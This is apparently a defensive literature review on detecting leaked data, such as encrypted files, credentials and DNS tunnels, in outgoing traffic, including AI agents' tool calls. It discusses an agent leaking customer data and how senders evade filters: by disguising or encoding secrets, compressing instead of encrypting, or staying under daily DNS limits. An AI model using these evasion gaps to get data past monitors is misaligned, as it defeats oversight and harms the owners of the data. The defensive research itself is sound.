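In *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware*, Ineza, Jackson and colleagues (2025) measured how the statistics of 26,482 files in eleven formats changed as more of each file was encrypted. For each additional tenth of a file encrypted, median entropy rose by about 0.35 bits per byte in XLS spreadsheets but only 0.0036 in MP4 videos, roughly a hundredth as much. They conclude that a threshold tuned on one type of file will not work reliably on another.

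### Why tests disagree about the same file

Entropy and chi-square both use only the byte counts, yet in the Kent study entropy flagged 46.8 percent of PNG images and chi-square 0.2 percent. The main reason is the length of the files. When the counts are nearly even, an approximate formula links the two measures, where H is the entropy and n is the number of bytes:

8 − H ≈ χ² ÷ (1.386 × n)

A fixed entropy threshold allows more unevenness in a longer file. The average PNG in the Kent sample was 778 KB. At that length, an entropy of 7.99 corresponds to a chi-square score of about 10,800, far above the cut-off of 293. Such an image can pass as random on entropy while clearly failing the chi-square test.

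In short files the mismatch is reversed. For a 5 KB file, an entropy of 7.99 corresponds to a chi-square score of about 70, and random bytes almost never score that low. On average, random data reaches an entropy of 7.99 only at about 18 KB. This probably explains most of the encrypted files that the entropy test missed at Kent. In the ENCOD measurements, no 8 KB encrypted fragment had an entropy above 7.984, so the Kent threshold would have missed all of them.

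The tests also disagree because they detect different patterns. A file whose bytes count from 0 to 255 repeatedly has the maximum entropy of 8, a mean of exactly 127.5 and a chi-square score of 0, so it passes three of the five Kent checks as random. It fails the other two because its serial correlation is about 0.98 and its estimate of pi is about 2.8. HEDGE would also reject the file, because its chi-square rule excludes scores that are too low as well as too high.

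*Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on fragments of equal length, which removes the effect of length. At 2 KB, chi-square did slightly better than the NIST suite on most formats but much worse on PNG and MP3. The researchers attribute this gap to the NIST tests also detecting runs and repeated sequences, which chi-square's byte counts don't capture.

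Whether a file is classified as random also depends on how the test results are combined. De Gaspari and colleagues classified a fragment as random if it passed most of the applicable NIST tests, whereas HEDGE requires a pass on every check. Compared with a majority vote, requiring every pass mislabels less compressed data as random but rejects more real ciphertext. Two products advertised as using "NIST randomness tests" could therefore give opposite verdicts on the same file.

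### What learned classifiers add

A chi-square test reduces 256 byte counts to one number, which doesn't show which bytes were too common or too rare. EnCoD, a neural network that De Gaspari and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes all 256 counts as input and learns the typical pattern for each format. They built a dataset of 200 million fragments, each between 512 bytes and 8 KB, from AES-encrypted data and seven compressed formats (ZIP, GZip, RAR, PNG, JPEG, MP3 and PDF).

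EnCoD, a neural network, was 86 percent accurate on 512-byte fragments and more than 90 percent accurate at 2 KB. Across all formats, it was more accurate than chi-square, the NIST suite and HEDGE at every length. Versions trained to separate a single format from encrypted data reached up to 100 percent accuracy at 8 KB for PDF, JPEG and MP3. On 2 KB PDF fragments, however, HEDGE and the NIST suite both did better than the network. Chi-square performed poorly at every length.

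In 2021 the team doubled the collection to 400 million fragments and 16 types of data, adding BZip2, xz, Office documents and five video formats. Accuracy fell to about 82 percent at 512 bytes and 92 percent at 8 KB. At 8 KB, the NIST suite was almost as accurate as EnCoD, while HEDGE was still about ten percentage points less accurate.

Those averages leave out xz. No method could separate it from encrypted data in 2 KB fragments, where accuracy was about 50 percent, the same as guessing. At 8 KB, EnCoD reached only about 70 percent. Since xz uses LZMA, this agrees with the Kent result for whole files. The two research groups used different samples and methods, and both found that this widely used compressor produces output very close to ciphertext.

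EnCoD's figures may be optimistic for other formats too. Its general-purpose archives all contained text from Wikipedia, and Casino and colleagues had found compressed text easier to recognise than compressed PDFs or MP3s, except in the smallest pieces. Its samples of five video formats were all re-encodings of one YouTube video. De Gaspari and colleagues also describe splitting the data into training and test sets by fragment rather than by file, so the network may have learned from other parts of the files it was tested on.

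EnCoD's PNG results need particular caution. The median entropy of its 2 KB PNG fragments was only 2.8 bits per byte, which is odd for a compressed format, whereas nearly half of the PNGs in the Kent study scored at least 7.99. One source of EnCoD's PNGs was a collection of images made to fool neural networks, and the format may have been easy to recognise because these images were unusual.

*Not on my watch* (Casino, Hurley-Smith and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with HEDGE and the Kent study, reports much better separation of encrypted from compressed data. It used the same ciphers and compression programs as HEDGE but longer segments, from 64 KB to 1,024 KB. The researchers calculated nine statistics for each segment, including entropy, chi-square and the balance of ones and zeros, and gave them to several learned classifiers. A random forest, which combines the votes of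 many decision trees, was 95.1 percent accurate at 64 KB, 98.1 percent at 256 KB and 100 percent at 1,024 KB.

This conflicts with the 2020 result less than it seems to, because Pont and colleagues applied one threshold to files of every length, while the newer classifiers learned a separate boundary for each length. That change alone makes entropy far more useful. At 64 KB, entropy alone had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of encrypted segments caught, of 0.919, and all nine statistics together scored 0.953. Adding chi-square to entropy raised the score by only 0.001, as the formula above suggests for segments of equal length.

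The choice of formats also contributed to the perfect score on megabyte segments. The 2025 experiments do not list LZMA or WebP, the two formats that caused the most false positives at Kent, so the score does not cover the hardest cases.

At 64 KB, machine learning made little difference. The random forest's accuracy of 95.1 percent is close to the 94.7 percent that HEDGE achieved on its own data in 2019. The 2025 paper's results at 64 KB imply that the system missed about 1 percent of encrypted segments and flagged about 9 percent of compressed ones as encrypted, although the paper's text describes it as detecting all encrypted files.

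The advantage over HEDGE appears at greater lengths. When Casino and colleagues retested HEDGE in 2025, its best F1 score fell from 0.94 at 64 KB to 0.68 at 1,024 KB. They attribute the fall to FIPS 140-2, an older set of four randomness tests that runs on blocks of 20,000 bits. A 1,024 KB file contains about 420 such blocks. If a single failure is enough to reject a file, long random files will often fail by chance, so more data helps only if the rule for rejecting a file accounts for its length.

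*MimeLens* (2026), a broader classifier, gave much less encouraging results. It assigns pieces of files to 99 types, and was right only 22 to 27 percent of the time on blocks from the middle of files. It recognised 98 percent of SVG images and 88 percent of CSV tables, both text formats, but none of the ZIP, 7z, JPEG, FLAC audio or encrypted blocks. It labelled 99.3 percent of 1,000 ciphertext blocks as generic binary data.

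The paper describes the middles of compressed and encrypted files as information-theoretically opaque to any classifier. EnCoD's results suggest this claim is too strong, at least for ZIP and JPEG, although choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among 99. A defender should not expect a general file classifier to match the results of a specialised one.

EnCoD's gain in speed is clearer. It took about half a millisecond per fragment, compared with 0.1 seconds for the NIST suite and 0.44 seconds for HEDGE. That difference would be noticeable in a filter that delays every outgoing call until it has a result.

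### Why the first bytes are misleading

In *Differential Area Analysis for Ransomware Attack Detection within Mixed File Datasets* (2021), Davies, Macfarlane and Buchanan measured entropy over the first 8 bytes of a file, then the first 16, and so on, and compared the resulting curve with the curve for random data. On a test set of 84,308 files, they reported that the first 192 bytes were enough to separate files encrypted by eight ransomware families from ordinary and compressed files with about 99.96 percent accuracy.

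The method works because most file formats begin with an orderly header, which ransomware usually overwrites. Over the first 40 bytes, files encrypted by ransomware averaged between 5.0 and 5.2 bits of entropy per byte. Ordinary ZIP files averaged 2.612, and ZIP files with encrypted contents averaged 2.611. The test detected the absence of a normal header, so it couldn't tell an encrypted archive from an unencrypted one. GZip files averaged 5.08 even though they are not encrypted, and Davies and colleagues left them out of the accuracy test.

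This is a serious limitation for outgoing files, because someone sending data out can use any standard archive program, while ransomware doesn't have to produce files that open normally. A filter can check ZIP files for encryption without statistics, because their headers record whether each file inside is encrypted.

### What carries over to attachments

A tool-call attachment usually arrives complete, whereas EnCoD and HEDGE were built for fragments and packets, which often lack a header and can't be opened as files. De Gaspari and colleagues accept that a parser, a program that reads a format's structure, can identify compressed content when enough of the file is present. Once a filter has decoded an attachment from Base64, it can try to decompress the archive or open the image. If that succeeds, ordinary DLP rules can search the contents for customer records, which is much more informative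 than knowing the file looked random.

This limits statistical tests mainly to checking files that no parser recognises, though they can also help with a tool that accepts very few formats. In the Kent study, chi-square flagged 95 percent of encrypted files and none of the 1,004 JPEGs, which suggests a true false-positive rate below about 0.3 percent for similar images. That makes it a good test for a tool that should receive only JPEGs, but on a general file-sharing tool the same threshold would flag nearly half of the WebP images and most LZMA archives.

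The accuracy figures apply less well to agent tool calls, because the experiments with HEDGE, EnCoD and the nine-statistic classifiers used equal numbers of encrypted and compressed samples. If only one in a thousand encrypted or compressed attachments were encrypted, and all were 64 KB long, about 2 percent of HEDGE's alerts would be for encrypted files.

Short tool-call arguments are smaller than any fragment these experiments tested. EnCoD's smallest fragments were 512 bytes, and Casino and colleagues left anything under 1 KB to future work.

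Ransomware also gives a defender more evidence than a leaking agent does. It rewrites many files in a short time, so the system that Casino and colleagues proposed in 2025 can count each program's suspicious writes and stop the program when the count passes a limit. Some ransomware detectors also compare a file's entropy before and after each change. An agent can leak a customer list in one call, and the filter may have no earlier version of the attachment for comparison.

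Casino and colleagues point out that an intruder may compress stolen data instead of encrypting it. Even if it scored perfectly in these experiments, a data loss prevention (DLP) filter that blocked only files labelled "encrypted" would release a ZIP file of stolen customer records and block a payroll department's password-protected payslips.

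## What tests on labelled passwords and keys found

Programmers sometimes accidentally publish source code that contains a password or key. Secret scanners search code for such credentials, and many use an entropy threshold. Unlike the file experiments, tests of these scanners cover random strings of a few dozen characters or fewer surrounded by ordinary text. Many tool-call arguments look similar.

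### How a scanner uses entropy

TruffleHog was one of the first scanners to rely on entropy. According to its original manual, which Kali Linux Tutorials reproduces, the program checked every change in a project's history for unbroken runs of more than 20 Base64 or hexadecimal characters and reported those with high Shannon entropy. Separately, it searched for known kinds of key with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a text format.

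*detect-secrets*, a scanner that Yelp released in 2018, has a separate entropy threshold for each alphabet. The defaults are 4.5 bits per character for Base64 and 3.0 for hexadecimal. Another scanner, tartufo, sets its default at 75 percent of the alphabet's maximum entropy, which gives the same two numbers. The widely used scanner Gitleaks applies a threshold of 3.5 to keys with no particular format.

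These thresholds suit long keys better than short ones. Length limits the score, so nothing shorter than 23 characters can reach 4.5. Random 32-character strings in Base64 average about 4.56, and many fall below the threshold by chance. The hexadecimal threshold of 3.0 has the opposite problem, because it flags strings that aren't secret. For example, Git, the software that most programmers use to track changes, labels each saved change with a 40-digit commit ID. These IDs average about 3.7 bits, so almost all of them exceed the threshold.

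Scanners therefore combine the score with other signals. *detect-secrets* uses regular expressions for structured keys, entropy for unstructured ones, and a keyword detector that checks for variable names such as "password", whatever the value. Filters then discard likely false alarms. The security company GitGuardian has a rule that combines two of these signals, firing when a word such as "token" comes just before a high-entropy string. As a last step, some scanners send the credential to the service that issued it to see whether it works.

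### The first large measurement

*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019), the first large-scale study of leaked keys, relied mainly on matching patterns. It covered 15 kinds of API key (a credential that lets one program use another) and four kinds of private key, all chosen for their distinctive formats. Amazon's access key IDs, for example, begin with "AKIA". The researchers searched new files on the code-sharing site GitHub for nearly six months, as well as a snapshot of 2.3 billion older files.

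The researchers then discarded a match if its entropy was more than three standard deviations from the average for that kind of key, if it contained a common English word of at least five letters, or if it contained four repeated or consecutive characters, such as "AAAA" or "ABCD".

They found 201,642 different keys and estimated that 89 percent were sensitive. The three filters together rejected only about 1 percent of the matches, so nearly all of the selection came from the patterns.

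Entropy alone did much worse. Meli and colleagues ran the then-current version of TruffleHog on the keys they had found, and it detected 25 percent of those from new files and 29 percent of those from the snapshot. Every key it detected had passed its entropy threshold, while its regular expressions would have caught only 19 and 22 percent. Length is probably part of the reason, because TruffleHog scored only runs longer than 20 characters and an Amazon access key ID has exactly 20.

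This comparison favours patterns, because the researchers studied only keys with a recognisable format. They left out passwords, which can be almost any string.

### Nine scanners on one benchmark

To compare scanners fairly, researchers needed strings already labelled as secret or harmless. *SecretBench* (2023) supplied 97,479 of them, collected from 818 GitHub projects with 761 regular expressions and checked by hand. Only 15,084 were real secrets, and removing duplicates left 4,457.

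For *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) ran nine scanners on the same projects. In the table, recall is the share of the 4,457 different secrets that a scanner found at least once. The maker of "Commercial X" did not want its name published.

| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
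| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| Commercial X | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 0.6% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

No scanner did well on both measures. TruffleHog, with its entropy option on, raised about 17 alerts for each correct one. The results probably overstate how well Gitleaks and TruffleHog perform, because the benchmark's makers used both to build it. The results may also understate every scanner's precision, since Basak and colleagues counted an alert as false if it didn't match a labelled secret, and the labels may not cover every secret in the projects.

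Basak and colleagues read a random sample of 50 false alarms from each scanner to find out what caused them. They blamed regular expressions that were too general, filters that missed obvious non-secrets, and entropy scores that failed to separate secrets from other text. They did not publish the share of false alarms due to each cause, so the study does not show how much entropy rules contributed.

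One example in the paper compares a 47-character random string with "ThisIsAReallyLongString". Both score about 4.1 bits per character, so no threshold would usefully separate them. The paper gives the dummy string the slightly higher score, but by the standard formula the random string scores higher, at 4.12 to 4.09.

### Harmless strings that look like keys

Most of the harmless strings in the benchmark were identifiers. The table groups the benchmark's labelled strings by type, using the counts that Basak and colleagues published.

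| Type of string | Labelled strings | Real secrets | Share of all harmless strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings and identifiers, such as commit IDs | 66,690 | 524 | 80% |
| Database and server addresses | 9,970 | 162 | 12% |
| Private keys | 8,584 | 5,789 | 3% |
| Authentication keys and tokens | 5,833 | 3,569 | 3% |
| API keys | 5,162 | 4,529 | 1% |
| Passwords, usernames and generic secrets | 1,240 | 511 | 1% |

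Regular expressions selected these strings, so an entropy threshold would flag a somewhat different set. But the largest group, commit IDs, is the one that entropy tests handle worst, because the characters in a commit ID are as evenly distributed as those in a hexadecimal key.

In *SecretSifter*, Gorijala (2026) tested nine scanners on the code that one organisation's web applications send to browsers, in which he had identified 198 exposed values. SecretFinder, which uses broad patterns for identifiers, hexadecimal and Base64, found 63 of them and raised 1,402 false alarms, mostly from the labels and fingerprints that software adds when it packages a web page.

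Scanner makers have responded by adding exceptions. According to a changelog reproduced by Safety CLI, the entropy detectors in *detect-secrets* began to ignore UUIDs and any line containing "id". These exceptions reduce false alarms, but they also make the detectors miss any real secret that matches them.

Test keys are harder to exclude. Programmers publish them so that others can check that a program works. They protect nothing, but they are real keys, so a test RSA key has the same statistics as any other RSA key. In the data from Meli and colleagues, the most common 0.1 percent of RSA private keys accounted for nearly half of all RSA keys found, and the researchers think these common keys were probably test keys.

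Images embedded in code as Base64 text should also easily exceed a threshold of 4.5, since most image formats are compressed. The benchmark has no separate category for them, so their share is unknown.

An entropy test can flag a plain list of characters as a secret. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, ran three scanners on 292,527 lines of code from four projects. Her own scanner, GitHub Autopilot, uses entropy only when no pattern matches. It raised ten alarms, all false, and the entropy test caused one of them. The flagged string was a list of the characters that may appear unaltered in a web address. Each character appears once, so the list has the highest possible entropy for its length.

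Mishra's results also show that false-alarm rates depend heavily on the choice of harmless data. On 700 harmless strings she constructed, GitHub Autopilot raised 17 false alarms and the other two scanners raised none. On the real code the order reversed, with 0.034 alarms per 1,000 lines for GitHub Autopilot, 0.208 for Gitleaks and 0.233 for TruffleHog. This comparison is partly unfair to the other two, because one of the projects was GitHub Autopilot itself, which contains many sample keys that it skips. Without that project, the totals were 10, 12 and 27 alarms, in the same order. Mishra attributes the reversal to the constructed set, which had too many bare Base64 strings and too little of the documentation and configuration text common in real projects.

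### Why passwords score low

A string needs at least 12 characters to reach a threshold of 3.5 bits, and many passwords are shorter than that. The string "password" scores 2.75, "hunter2" scores 2.81, and "mcjrx4" scores only 2.58 even though it looks random.

Shannon entropy also does not measure password strength. The formula counts the characters in the chosen password, but strength depends on how many other passwords the person might have chosen. A long phrase of common words can therefore score higher than a short, randomly generated password, even though the phrase is easier to guess.

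When Loo (2018) announced Yelp's scanner in *Yelp's Secret Detector*, he warned that it might miss "inherently bad passwords", because Shannon entropy assumes that secrets are partly random. Some researchers define passwords partly by their low entropy. Biringa and Kul (2025), in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, count a short secret as a password if its entropy is below 3.5.

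Only 150 of the benchmark's 15,084 real secrets are passwords, so there is less data on them than on keys. TruffleHog found 10 of the 60 different passwords, and Gitleaks found 51. In the same projects, TruffleHog found 65 of 66 secret database and server addresses, so its overall recall of 52 percent is a poor guide to how well it finds any one kind of secret.

### Whether context makes up for the weakness

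Scanner developers can reply that few scanners still use entropy alone, and that the text around a string provides information the entropy score doesn't. Several studies have measured how much each added signal helps.

The easiest signal to check is whether the string contains ordinary words. *Rare Not Random*, a post by the maintainer of a scanner called Betterleaks, tests this on CredData, another collection of labelled strings from real projects. The post also tests a replacement for entropy. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and a common word is usually one token while an unusual string breaks into many. The replacement method divides a string's length by its number of tokens and flags a low result. "Mcjrx4" in lower case breaks into four tokens, or 1.5 characters per token, which is below the cut-off of 2.5.

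| Test applied to strings that a pattern had already picked out | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of at least 3.5 | 21.1% | 70.4% |
| Entropy and a word filter | 76.6% | 67.1% |
| Characters per token | 57.3% | 98.6% |
| Characters per token and a word filter | 80.4% | 95.8% |

The word filter removes most of the entropy test's false alarms but can't recover the 30 percent of secrets that the test missed. Counting tokens catches nearly all of those, because it measures how unfamiliar a string is rather than how evenly its characters are distributed. It still misses passwords such as "password123", which are close to ordinary language.

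Entropy still helped when combined with the token count. When the maintainer built the token count into a complete scanner, adding a low entropy threshold to its general rule cut false alarms from 1,722 to 1,031 and lost only 47 of 10,843 correct detections. That seems a fair measure of what entropy can add after a better test has already separated most passwords and keys from other text.

Nearby text helps more, and language models can use it without a list of keywords. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) gave models each labelled string from the SecretBench data and a 200-character window of surrounding code. GPT-4o, with a few examples in its instructions, reached 93 percent precision and 95 percent recall. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model the researchers trained for the task, wrongly flagged 4 of 1,500 harmless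 strings and missed 37 of 1,500 secrets.

The trained model's result may be inflated. Fewer than a third of the benchmark's real secrets are distinct, so a random split would put copies of the same secret in both the training and test sets. Secrets also made up half of the test strings. If only one string in a thousand were a secret, about 27 percent of alerts would be real at the same error rates. That is far better than an entropy threshold could achieve, but it depends on first using a pattern to select candidate strings.

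*WildCode Revisited* (2025) describes a test on messages instead of code, a search for keys that people had pasted into coding conversations with a chatbot. Regular expressions flagged 1,380 conversations, a trained classifier reduced these to 209, and manual inspection found real API secrets in 111 of those. The classifier raised precision from at least 8 percent to 53 percent, but the counts don't show how many real secrets it discarded.

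Scanners can also miss credentials when the surrounding context is missing. Mishra found that TruffleHog detected 67 percent of credentials when each was alone in a file, and all of them when several appeared together. It never reported an Amazon access key ID by itself, but always reported it when the matching secret key was nearby. In a realistic settings file, it detected 83 percent of credentials.

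*Argus* (2025), a scanner made of several language-model agents, examines the string first, then the code around it, then evidence from elsewhere in the project. The last step is for cases such as a private key in its own file, which has every feature of a real secret but no surrounding text to explain it. A tool call often has little context too, perhaps only the tool and argument names, although a defender may also have a record of the agent's session.

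The most reliable way to tell whether a suspected key works is to check it with the service that issued it. Joe Leon of Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, writes in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* that scanners in 2019 relied on entropy and a few regular expressions, and produced far more false alarms than customers would accept. By 2022, TruffleHog was running this live check on each supported key (Ayrey 2022, *Introducing TruffleHog v3*).

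When Basak and colleagues turned this option on, TruffleHog's precision rose from 6 to 90 percent, and its alerts fell from about 91,000 to 611. Correct alerts fell from more than 5,400 to roughly 550. Many of the lost correct alerts were probably for keys that no longer worked, which a defender can ignore. But the check also misses a working key if the issuing service can't be reached, and it can't verify a secret that has no issuing service, such as the password to a private file.

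Gorijala's test suggests that the trade-off persists. On the web applications, TruffleHog had a precision of 90 percent but found only 36 percent of the exposed values. Gorijala's own scanner, SecretSifter, combines an entropy threshold of 3.5 with patterns, variable names and long lists of known noise. It found 80 percent of the values with a precision of 87 percent. Results at other organisations will probably differ, because he developed SecretSifter knowing which kinds of credential this organisation used, and 40 of the 198 values were identifiers that are not secret on their own.

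Better context does not settle every case, because people and models disagree about what counts as a secret. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a companion study to Gorijala's, GPT-5.5 reviewed 247 strings that another language model had picked out as secrets and agreed on 207. Some errors in the study by Rahman and colleagues were similar disagreements, over public keys that the benchmark's makers had labelled as sensitive.

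### Secrets in their original form

Almost every secret in these tests was in the form its owner would use. Programmers had leaked them by mistake and were not trying to get them past a filter. An Amazon key still began with "AKIA", and a password still came after the word "password". Someone who disguises a secret before sending it can remove those clues, so the recall figures above don't show how many disguised secrets a scanner would find.

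Some scanners undo common encodings before they look for patterns. According to Truffle Security, TruffleHog decodes four, including Base64. GitGuardian's scanner recognises certain keys in Base64. This helps only with encodings the scanner expects. Mishra names encoded credentials as a gap in her own tests and thinks this gap probably hides further faults.

The closest thing to disguised data is 37 settings in Gorijala's benchmark, which the applications' programmers had encrypted and then published along with the key. SecretSifter recovered all 37 by recognising a fixed marker at the start of the encrypted text and decrypting the rest with the key beside it. The other eight scanners, at their default settings, found none of them. SecretSifter could not decrypt data from a sender who kept the key private.

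These scanners also look only for credentials. A stolen customer list or contract has no key format, no variable name that identifies it and no service that can confirm it, so it would lack most of the signals that compensated for the weaknesses of entropy checks in these tests.

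## What measurements of network traffic found

Someone who steals a contract or a customer list has to send all of it somewhere, so some researchers have measured how much information a computer sends to each destination over a day, instead of judging whether any one message looks random. The best evidence comes from live networks, because they carry everything that ordinary software sends. Other researchers built hidden channels in a laboratory. Those experiments work well for finding out whether a test can detect such channels, but they give poor estimates of false alarms.

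### Why single lookups are hard to judge

Before connecting to a website, a computer looks up the site's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends the site's name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't already have the address, it sends the name on to the domain's name server, so whoever runs that server sees the name. A name can contain data, and sending data this way is called DNS tunnelling. Even networks that block most outside connections usually let lookups through, and an agent can trigger a lookup by using a tool that opens a web address.

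Long, random-looking names can come from harmless software as well as from tunnelling. In *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013) examined one day of traffic at a national research laboratory, where about 9,400 computers made 35 million lookups. More than 76,000 of the names were over 100 characters long, not counting the registered domain at the end. Spotify, the backup service CrashPlan and the antivirus company Sophos all generated long, opaque names for harmless purposes. A filter that flagged every long name would have raised tens of thousands of false alarms that day.

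Security features add randomness too. Some resolvers randomly switch letters between upper and lower case to make replies harder for an attacker to forge. Paxson and colleagues identified 205 clients that did this on a university campus. They ignored letter case for those clients because the random capitals would have greatly inflated the estimates.

A sender can also hide data in names that look ordinary. A computer that looks up one of two normal names each day could convey one bit by its choice, and no test of a single lookup would detect it. But at that rate, a 32-byte key would take 256 days to send. To send data faster, the sender has to make more lookups or put more data into each one, and either increases the total amount of data in the lookups.

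### Measuring a day's total

Paxson and colleagues grouped lookups by client and registered domain and estimated how much information each group could have conveyed in 24 hours. Their system compresses the list of names with three programs and keeps the smallest result. Because lookups often repeat whole names, it also tries storing each different name once and replacing the list with position numbers. It does the same for the record types requested and for the gaps between lookups, measured in units of 10 milliseconds, then adds the three sizes.

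All these steps are reversible, so the total is an upper bound on the information sent, whatever encoding the sender used. The researchers tested this by sending compressed files through four kinds of hidden channel, including one that used only timing. The estimates were 5 to 11 percent above the true size.

Compressing every group would be slow, so the system first calculates a cruder bound. For the names, it is:

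bound in bytes = C + (L × log₂ D) ÷ 8

Here L is the number of lookups, D is the number of different names, and C is the total length of those different names. If a client makes 1,000 lookups using just two different 15-character names, the raw total is 15,000 characters, but the bound is 30 + (1,000 × 1) ÷ 8 = 155 bytes. If it looks up 1,000 different 40-character names instead, the bound is about 41,000 bytes. If the bounds for names, types and timing add up to less than the daily limit, the system can discard the group without compressing anything.

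Smuggling therefore shows up in the total amount of new text a computer sends to one domain, even when it doesn't show up in single lookups. A DNS name can have at most 255 characters, so a one-megabyte file needs at least about 4,000 lookups. Each name might pass for one of Sophos's, but together they contain a large amount of new text. Popular websites also receive thousands of lookups, but mostly for the same few names, which compress to very little.

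Simpler totals worked much worse. When Paxson and colleagues added up the lengths of all the names sent to each domain, they got 200 times as many alerts. Counting each distinct name's length only once still produced five times as many, and it missed data hidden in the pattern of repeated names.

### Fifty-nine tunnels in 230 billion lookups

The researchers ran the method on 230 billion lookups from six sources. Three of the networks recorded which computer made each lookup, as a company's own monitor could. The researchers set the limit for these networks at 4 kB (4,096 bytes) a day for each client and domain. The other sources mostly combined the lookups of many users, so the researchers raised the limit to 10 kB to keep their work manageable.

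| Source of the lookups | Days analysed | Daily limit | Domains flagged | Confirmed tunnels | New domains to check in a typical week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research laboratory | 1,212 | 4 kB | 362 | 0 | 2.0 |
| National research laboratory | 2,565 | 4 kB | 433 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Supercomputer centre | 1,642 | 4 kB | 38 | 0 | 0.15 |
| University campus | 45 | 10 kB | 371 | 0 | 32 |
| Chinese university networks | 5 | 10 kB | 67 | 0 | not available |
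| Feed from over 100 sites, mainly one US internet provider | 53 | 10 kB | 5,256 | 57 | 358 |

The weekly workload is low because the same harmless domains exceed the limit day after day, and an analyst has to clear each one only once. On one example day at the industrial laboratory, 45 million lookups went to about 65,000 domains. Twelve domains that reached the last stage of filtering exceeded the limit. Analysts would already have cleared eleven of them, leaving one to investigate.

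Most of these investigations are short. For example, if Google's domain exceeds the limit, an analyst can reason that a thief could receive the data only by controlling Google's name servers, which would be a much bigger emergency than one leak. Other common causes of exceeding the limit were internet providers, software licence servers, antivirus services and misconfigured programs that repeated a failed lookup thousands of times.

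Of the 833 domains flagged at the first three networks, two were confirmed tunnels, four had links to malware, and 41 remained unexplained. Even if all 41 were harmful, about 94 percent of the alerts were false alarms. But the alerts came from the equivalent of nearly 15 years of monitoring, or about one a week. A security team has time to investigate that many, so a filter with such poor precision can still be useful.

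The researchers did not identify any of the 59 confirmed tunnels as data theft. Staff at the national laboratory had set up both tunnels found there to get free internet access at Wi-Fi hotspots. In the large feed, 42 domains belonged to a product for evading censorship and ten to a company that offered free Wi-Fi through tunnelling. The purpose of the other five is unknown. The study is therefore good evidence that the method finds tunnels in real traffic with a manageable workload, but the evidence that it can detect data theft comes from the mathematics and the researchers' own test transfers.

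Paxson and colleagues' claim that the method has no false negatives holds only above its limit of 4 kB a day. A sender who stays within that limit can still smuggle out 128 32-byte keys a day, or about 1.5 MB over a year. The guarantee also applies to one client and one domain at a time, so it doesn't cover data spread thinly across many clients or domains.

Lowering the limit rapidly increases analysts' workload. At the industrial laboratory, a limit of 256 bytes would have given them about 50 times as many domains to check as a limit of 4,096 bytes. The number of domains was roughly proportional to the limit raised to the power −1.38. If that trend continued down to 32 bytes, well below the measured range, analysts would have about 800 times as many domains to check, or around 1,600 a week. Checking daily totals can therefore catch the theft of a large file with a reasonable workload, but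 it isn't a practical way to catch the theft of one key.

### Newer tests on DNS tunnels

Most later research on DNS tunnelling has trained classifiers on examples of tunnels and normal traffic, often with high reported scores. *Domainator* (2025), which describes a system for identifying the malware behind a tunnel, cites one earlier classifier with an accuracy above 95 percent and another with a precision of 98 percent. However, it notes that research on DNS tunnels has barely dealt with traffic from real malware. A classifier can score well by learning the patterns of a few tunnelling programs, so a high score is weak evidence that it will detect a new program.

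Later that year, *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025) compared Domainator with a new method based on locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar items similar short codes. The new method's false-positive rate was 96 percent lower. The paper attributes the difference to Domainator's reliance on features of individual characters, which did not carry over well to unfamiliar tunnels. Entropy is also a measure of characters, so an entropy threshold tuned on known tunnels could easily have the same weakness.

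The comparison left out two malware families, RogueRobin-PS and Saitama, because they sent too little traffic for a meaningful evaluation. Defenders most need help with such cases, since a tunnel that sends little traffic also stays under a daily limit.

A detector that scores each lookup separately may raise too many false alarms even if its false-positive rate is low. At a rate of 0.04 percent, 35 million harmless lookups a day would produce 14,000 false alarms. Grouping lookups before scoring them, as Paxson and colleagues did, reduces the number of decisions that can go wrong.

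Harmless services that create names automatically are still a problem for detectors. *From Graphs to Gates* (2025), which introduces another DNS-tunnel detector, identifies three gaps in earlier research. One is reliable detection when a tunnel uses an unfamiliar tool or when the traffic includes wildcard DNS responses. A wildcard lets a domain's owner provide an answer for every possible name under the domain, so a service can invent a new name for each customer, file or request, and the resulting lookups can look very much like a tunnel. The long names from Spotify and Sophos that the national laboratory recorded in 2011 show that this problem occurs in real traffic, and they test a detector better than ordinary website names do.

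### Removing what the recipient already knows

Compression removes repetition, but much web traffic is also predictable because the browser sends back what the website supplied. When someone clicks a link, the address it sends may be long and full of random characters, but the click reveals only which link the person chose.

In *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic*, Borders and Prakash (2009) set out to measure what remains after removing this predictable content. Borders's patent application from the same year, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (2009), describes the procedure and its results. The software reads each page a browser receives, lists its links, and runs its scripts to find links they create. It then counts only each outgoing request's differences from the expected requests, the choice of link, and the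 timing.

Suppose a page has 64 links of one type and the user clicks one within three seconds of the previous request. The software counts 2 bits for the type of link, log₂ 64 = 6 bits for which link was clicked and 6 bits for the timing, for a total of 14 bits, or less than two bytes. If the requested address matches none of the expected ones, the software also counts the edit distance, the size of the changes needed to turn the closest expected address into the requested one.

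Borders collected 507,505 requests from ten people's normal browsing over 30 days. The average request was 980 bytes long. Discarding standard headers reduced this to 243 bytes, and gzip, a general-purpose compressor with access to all earlier requests and responses, reduced it to 132. The new method, which used knowledge of how browsers work, reduced it to 15.8 bytes and on average discounted 98.5 percent of the bytes in a request.

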